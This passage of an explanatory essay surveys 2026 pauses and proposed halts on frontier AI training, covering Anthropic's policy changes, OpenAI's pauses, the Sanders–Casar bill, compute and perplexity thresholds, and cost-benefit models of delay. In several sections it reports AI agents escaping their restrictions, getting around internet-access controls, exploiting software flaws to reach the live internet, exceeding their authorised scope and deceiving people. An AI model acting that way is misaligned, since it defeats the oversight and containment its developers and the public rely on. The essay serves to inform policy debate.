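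Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practice badly inadequate, so he doesn't think improving it justifies speeding up the race to superintelligence. He also points out that Amodei's own account allows a company to set an example from second place. In terms of the race model, a careful newcomer may make precautions easier for everyone, but it also adds a team and shrinks the leader's margin. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest against staying at the front, which Amodei defends mainly by saying that it gives Anthropic more influence.

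### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund show was at first limited to an "extreme emergency". It later grew broader, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection.

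Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, without any incident prompting it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason close to the race model's logic: if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

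Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in the race model.

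Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a stop. However, a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments, and a published report that the risk is too high would attract less attention.

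Outsiders can only partly check the new policy. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, but requires an independent review only when a report covers a model of the highest class and has significant redactions. Williams and Freund also feared that companies that had copied the original framework would use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by 8 July and kept the appendix on competitors.

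### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its own agents escaped their restrictions. On 20 July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI stated that the pause "did not halt all research". It also held back its largest planned training run, which it said it restarted on 28 August.

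OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences. Its monitoring continued afterwards and, by the company's estimate, takes up roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. This is the trade-off between safety and speed in the race model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that Meta was speeding up in the same weeks. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training after incidents of its own.

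The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access. OpenAI ended that training run permanently. On 25 September it announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* (inference means running a trained model). The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for further gaps. ChatGPT and its paid service for developers kept running. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not specified which other models the pause covered.

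OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the tests, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws before resuming training.

But outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

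In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. It complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It also proposed a limit on superintelligence and announced that it would publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. There is reason to be wary of publishing this, because in the race model, openness about capability alone can add to the danger among hostile rivals. A leader that sees others close behind gives up precautions. OpenAI lacked information about its rivals' safety, and the race model does not include teams sharing that kind of information.

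OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests. Shelving a release can be expensive, but it does not by itself stop a company from training the next model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

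### The White House accord

A shared agreement could reduce the disadvantage a developer faces if it slows down alone. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed months of incidents and recent public calls for a slower pace from the heads of several AI companies. According to the Associated Press, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump said he would name someone to supervise the accord.

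None of these measures limits how fast a company may train models. The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor could still supply some of the information about rivals' safety that OpenAI found missing, if the auditor sees enough and can publish it. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had gone further by promising outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI had made the same promise. Mowshowitz praises these promises but thinks neither company has fully kept its own, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

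### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

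The delay applied only to the next model, and Anthropic kept selling its existing ones. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that the company had released two updated models on 9 November. It also argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when pretraining starts. The one piece of outside evidence is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

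*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This matches the version of the race model in which every team knows the others' strength and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It also gives reason to doubt that voluntary delays will get much longer while the race stays close. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

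It is unclear how investors viewed the new delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to speed up its own research. Anthropic's other measure addresses this with a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. If a company trained such a model every 90 days and made no progress during the wait, each cycle would take about 16% longer. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because the company could keep using older models in those 14 days.

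Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and he wants Congress to require a longer wait from every leading developer. Until then, Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge the difficult cases, but as Tech Trenches notes, he does not say that anyone checks whether Anthropic observes the wait.

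## What exactly would a halt stop?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to pause some of its own training runs for a few weeks. Proposals for a halt that binds every developer differ widely. Some would stop all training above a certain size, some would stop only the creation of superintelligence, and others would stop the construction of data centres. A person can support one of these and oppose the others.

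### Early proposals

Samuel Butler's 1863 proposal to destroy every machine was the broadest. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he made fun of how hard it is to draw a narrower line. The people of an imaginary country argue for years over whether to spare a kind of mangle, a device for pressing laundry. They finally judge it dangerous and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a limit just long enough to include the mangle.

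In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed stopping research itself. He argued in *Wired* magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could each produce things that copy themselves, and that a small group could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone. He concluded that people should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would sacrifice their benefits and drive the work underground. He preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", in which a field continues but researchers give up specific dangerous parts. For example, nanotechnology research could continue as long as nobody built machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Most of the recent proposals for AI follow this pattern. But the dangerous parts are harder to separate in AI, because the same training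 that makes a model more useful can also make it more dangerous.

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas instead proposed capping the power of computer processors, reasoning that nobody could run an AGI without fast ones. He later gave up the idea because he no longer thought anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

Hardware has since become a target again, on a larger scale. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a law on AI safety. Stopping data centres has some popular support, but often for reasons other than AI safety. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones.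 Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the best-known call for a pause in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly do so. Other AI development could continue. The laboratories were meant to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but the six-month minimum did not depend on whether they succeeded. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

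In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement with a different target, superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Even a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would therefore remain prohibited without strong public support. The statement did not include a test for superintelligence or name anyone to enforce the prohibition.

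The letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026 was milder than either. It concerned an international effort to slow AI development, which could lead to a halt but is not one itself.

Others have called for a treaty, including Miotti and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama in 2026. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". But in September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) notes that in the same week, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI.

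Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded by asking every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. He also wanted licences for AI companies and liability for the harm they cause. This is close to fine-grained relinquishment, but some academics want to stop much more. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that developers immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates an international halt with China.

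### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put the most detailed proposal before Congress. Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders' office presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta had once written that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous.

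The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train a covered system, modify or fine-tune one (that is, train a finished model further), or deploy one that was not already released. Read literally, this would also prevent a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

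After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. The ban on superintelligence would remain and would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions.

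People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which could mean losing its authorisation to operate and forfeiting assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. ChatGPT and similar products would not automatically become illegal, though their successors would probably arrive more slowly.

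Several employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

Neither version has left committee, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again. The Democrats' victory in November improved its prospects, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants her party to take it up on the first day of the new Congress. If it passed, it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he has promised to "only encourage superintelligence".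 He apparently meant AI in general, since he had just told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

### OpenAI's moving limit

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have proposed something between a halt and ordinary development. In the post of 30 November 2026 that also defended OpenAI's September pause, they called for limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control to build it, and they asked other leading developers to make the same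 commitment.

A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold in a series. The first would concern monitorability, or whether people can reliably follow what a model is doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the plan to an essay OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. The plan also resembles a position Altman and Brockman took in 2023 with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

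The plan would stop a developer only if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman relied on agreement between companies and did not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Amodei's plan of the same day would instead put such decisions into law, along with a waiting period between model generations. So far, OpenAI's main concrete step has been its promise to publish its own progress.

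| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it | Who would enforce it | What would stay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time | Laboratories, or governments if they did not act | Other AI development |
| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named | AI short of superintelligence |
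| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing outright; AI development would slow down | Open | International agreement | Governments | Development at a slower pace |
| Treaty as a route to Miotti's ban, 2026 | Superintelligence | Open | The governments that signed it | The same governments | AI short of superintelligence |
| Sanders–Casar pause, September 2026 | Training or changing systems of 10^25 operations or more, and releasing new ones | Temporary | A staffed department with safety rules in place | The US government | Smaller systems, and use of those already released |
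| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with its "precursor characteristics" | Permanent | A new act of Congress | The US government | Advanced systems that the department approves |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Going past an agreed level of capability | Until safeguards catch up | Proof of adequate safeguards | Developers, by agreement | Everything below the current limit |

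### Stopping research or deployment

A halt can apply to research, training runs, abilities or deployment. Research is the hardest to define. A mathematician with a whiteboard may find a better way to train models, and an engineer who studies how models deceive people may learn how to make them more capable. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work, so it already depends on distinguishing that work from research that makes models more capable.

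A halt on recursive self-improvement, though it sounds more precise, would also have to define what it bans. If a law banned only self-improvement without human input, a company could get around it by having a person approve each step. By Amdahl's law, if people still did one per cent of the work, development could be up to a hundred times as fast as before. A useful rule would therefore have to limit the share of the work machines do or the speed of the whole process, and both are hard to measure from outside.

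Deployment is much easier to observe, because customers can see when a company releases a product. But a rule about public release does not cover what happens before it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a company can use an unreleased model to develop the next one. The bill's sponsors therefore have good reason to require approval of development plans as well as finished products.

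### Counting the training compute

A rule about training runs can use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For today's language models there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 operations per token, or 9 × 10^25 in total.

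That is nine times the threshold of the Sanders–Casar pause, but slightly below the FRONTIER Act's 10^26. CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills, gives the same 10^26 threshold for another Senate bill, S. 2938. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed that limit. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the Sanders–Casar pause would cover slightly smaller systems than the 2023 letter did.

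Compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run in the example would take 50,000 chips about 52 days.

However, training compute doesn't measure what a model can do, which is where the danger comes from. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 9 × 10^24 operations and fall below the bill's threshold, though it might be only somewhat less capable.

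Better methods also weaken a fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in three years. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered a more extreme case, a conceptual breakthrough that would let AGI run on far less hardware. The bill's annual adjustment could keep up with steady improvement if the department knew how fast methods were improving. But a sudden breakthrough could make the threshold useless before the next adjustment. The formula also leaves out the computing a finished model uses to work on a problem, even though a model can often solve harder problems when it has more time to reason.

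### Testing for abilities

A limit on ability applies directly to what people fear, so a cheaper training method would not get around it. But small changes in wording can greatly affect what it covers. The bill's sponsors have defined superintelligence in at least two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The 23 September press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains.

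The first version would ban AGI as well as superintelligence. It might even apply to Astra, a model on sale now, because Brockman suggested on the day of its release that it could qualify as AGI. The second version would ban less, but a court would still have to decide which domains count and whether to compare the AI with an average person or an expert.

The ban on precursor characteristics could take effect earlier than either. Even Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception. If any capacity to deceive people triggered the ban, it would cover much of the current industry, so the department would need to set a threshold.

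Even with a precise definition, a developer may break the ban before anyone can tell, because a model cannot be tested until it exists. A developer can test smaller models and extrapolate, or pause a long training run at intervals to test the unfinished model, but new abilities may appear between tests or only after someone gives the model better tools. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams. They fear that judging models case by case would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Tests are still worth requiring because they can show that a model is dangerous, but a model that passes may not be safe.

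OpenAI hopes perplexity can help here. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse of the probabilities a model gives to the words that actually come next. If a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers can measure perplexity throughout a training run and predict it fairly well from smaller runs, so they could stop before reaching a limit. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses.

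Diario TI reports that Pachocki acknowledged that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare with one another and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

Perplexity is an especially poor guide to how far a model exceeds people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, though those models were far from superintelligent. Altman and Brockman propose combining perplexity with other evaluations, but those would have to provide the comparison with people, and they would face the same difficulties as any other test of ability.

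## Would a halt do more good than harm?

Even if governments settled on a definition and every developer it covered obeyed, a halt could be a mistake. It would postpone whatever good advanced AI can do, and it would reduce the danger only if people used the time to make AI safer or to prepare for it.

### What people could do with the time

Supporters of a halt argue that safety research has fallen behind. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training because their safeguards needed work, and those models were still well short of superintelligence. Rapid development makes it harder to catch up. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a safety method that takes two years to develop has to work on models that can complete tasks 64 times as long as when the research began.

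Opponents reply that safety researchers need the models that a halt would prevent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects only moderate progress on safety until a system capable of AGI exists. Researchers could then probe that system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier moderate pace, and then a long period of very little progress. He would therefore move quickly towards AGI and pause briefly before deploying it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

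This is a good argument against a halt that continues after researchers have learned all they can from existing models. They are nowhere near that point, since current models deceive people and escape their restrictions, and nobody can reliably prevent either. Bostrom's timetable is also an assumption, and it requires researchers to contain a dangerous system while they study it. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July and again in September, and those agents were much weaker than the system he has in mind.

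Supporters also argue that a halt is easier to undo than a loss of control. Bostrom answers that ordinary deaths are irreversible too, and about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The surgery comparison suits the elderly and the gravely ill, but a healthy 20-year-old might sensibly wait for a better surgeon. A surgeon also needs the patient's consent.

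A halt would also give legislatures, schools and hospitals time to catch up. Bostrom worries that it could have the opposite effect, because people learn to live with AI by using weaker versions of it. That would be a problem mainly if the halt withdrew models already on sale. A hospital that kept today's models for another five years would have longer to learn what they get wrong than it does now, when new ones arrive every few months.

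### What the public wants

Few people outside the AI companies have had any say in how much risk those companies take. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten respondents called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

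People who answer "too fast" do not necessarily want a halt, however. When YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults in mid-September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

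Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and less time to wait for better odds, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. The Associated Press poll loosely fits this, since people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, but CBS News found that views did not closely follow age.

The polls show support for a slower pace, and perhaps for a temporary pause that China joins, but little support for a permanent ban on AI. They cover only Americans, though people everywhere would bear the risk.

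### The cost of a year's delay

Amodei objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how developers build AI. The useful comparison is therefore between the risk today and the risk after a delay.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose that successful AI would end all deaths and failed AI would kill everyone. Let *p* be the chance of failure if developers launch now, and *q* the chance if they wait a year. Somebody alive today then has a 1 − *p* chance of reaching the good outcome if developers launch now. If they wait, the chance is 0.9925 × (1 − *q*), because that person must also survive the year. Waiting is better when

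*p* − *q* > 0.0076 × (1 − *p*)

When the risk from AI is small, a year's delay must lower it by about 0.75 percentage points for its benefits to equal its harms. The required reduction falls to 0.6 points when the risk is 20% and to 0.4 points when it is 50%. This is because people who die during the delay lose only a chance of a very long life, and that chance is smaller when AI is more dangerous.

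A ten-year halt has to achieve much more. If the risk starts at 20%, the halt would have to bring it below about 14%, and lower still once we account for the ageing of today's population.

Delay also does less harm if AI offers smaller benefits. Suppose AI gives everyone 20 extra years, so that average remaining life rises from 40 years to 60. A person who dies during the year of delay misses those 20 years, while the average person loses all 60 in a catastrophe. At low levels of risk, the break-even reduction is then a third of the earlier figure, or 0.25 points.

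Bostrom's simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that success would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without a launch, people have about 40 years left. If *p* is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk below 97%. If success gives only 60 years, the limit drops to 33%. Both figures count against a permanent ban, but because the model leaves out delay, neither shows that waiting a few years for better odds would be wrong.

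### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model finds the best delay for people alive today. If safety work lowers the remaining risk by a fraction *g* each year, then

best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, which he sets at 2.5%, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting stops being worthwhile after eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

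Very fast and very slow progress in reducing the risk both favour a short wait. If researchers halve the risk every year, they soon finish the most valuable work. If they reduce it by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, unless the starting risk is very high.

The choice of 2.5% matters a great deal. Bostrom gets it by turning 40 years of remaining life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. In reality only about 0.75% of people die in a given year, because most people are young or middle-aged. Putting the real figure into the same formula gives much longer delays:

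| Risk today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The last column overstates long delays because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The right answer for a ten-year halt lies between the two columns. For a halt of a year or two, 0.75% is much closer to the truth, so Bostrom's model makes short halts look about three times as harmful as they are.

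He adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less, while expecting a much better life after AGI shortens it. In another version, safety tests give a rough idea of how dangerous a system is. The best policy is then for developers to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date.

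Medical progress without superintelligence could change the answer more than any of these. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would do less harm than a ten-year delay would today. This partly answers the objection that people would die because a halt delayed cures, since most of the proposals would let medical researchers keep using existing models and specialised ones. But it depends on a breakthrough against ageing that nobody has made yet.

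In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom claims less for the paper. When he posted it on LessWrong, he wrote that he had meant to include an analysis centred on humanity's long-term survival but left it out for length. In the discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

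### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that if future lives count as much as present ones, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies could lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

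On that view, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. The break-even figure for people alive today, 0.75 points, is 7.5 million times as large. Delay can also be justified over a shorter period. If only the next thousand years counted, a year would be a thousandth of the total, so lowering the risk by 0.1 points would be enough to break even.

Taken literally, this would justify almost any sacrifice by the living, and few voters would agree to that. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments therefore cannot base catastrophe policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on prevention. The economist Charles Jones reached a similar result for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In most of the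 cases he examined, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing. A halt that cost 1% of GDP a year could pass the same test, but only if it reduced the risk as much as that spending would.

### Growth against survival

AI could make people richer as well as extend their lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept to become much richer. In his main model, AI raises the yearly growth of consumption from 2% to 10% but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone.

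The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. If γ is 2, a year of life is then worth 6 units of well-being at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. Because extinction would reduce this to 0, even infinite consumption would justify at most a 1-in-7 risk of extinction. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

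Jones's model gives these limits on the acceptable risk:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the first row unappealing because, with a γ of 1 or less, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. He notes that much economic research uses values above 1. If he is right, prosperity alone justifies only a small risk, and the strongest case against a halt is that AI could improve medicine and lengthen lives. A longer life can offset a risk to life directly, whereas extra money matters less as people get richer.

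Jones and Bostrom (2003) compare different choices, which is why their results seem to conflict when Jones gives more weight to the future. Jones compares using AI at its present risk with never using it, while Bostrom compares using it sooner with using it later. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, giving the future more weight lowers Jones's acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. If a halt makes AI safer, later generations still get those longer lives, with a delay of a few years.

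Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses for safety work and growth from sources other than AI. These additions weakened the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version a pause was the best choice in some cases where it had not been in the original.

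Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from deploying AGI. The model also suggests that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the heads of AI companies, who also stand to gain money and influence from an early launch.

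### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

The compute overhang objection is that engineers could keep making faster chips, and theorists could keep finding better algorithms, during a halt on training. Developers could use several years of improvements at once when the halt ended.

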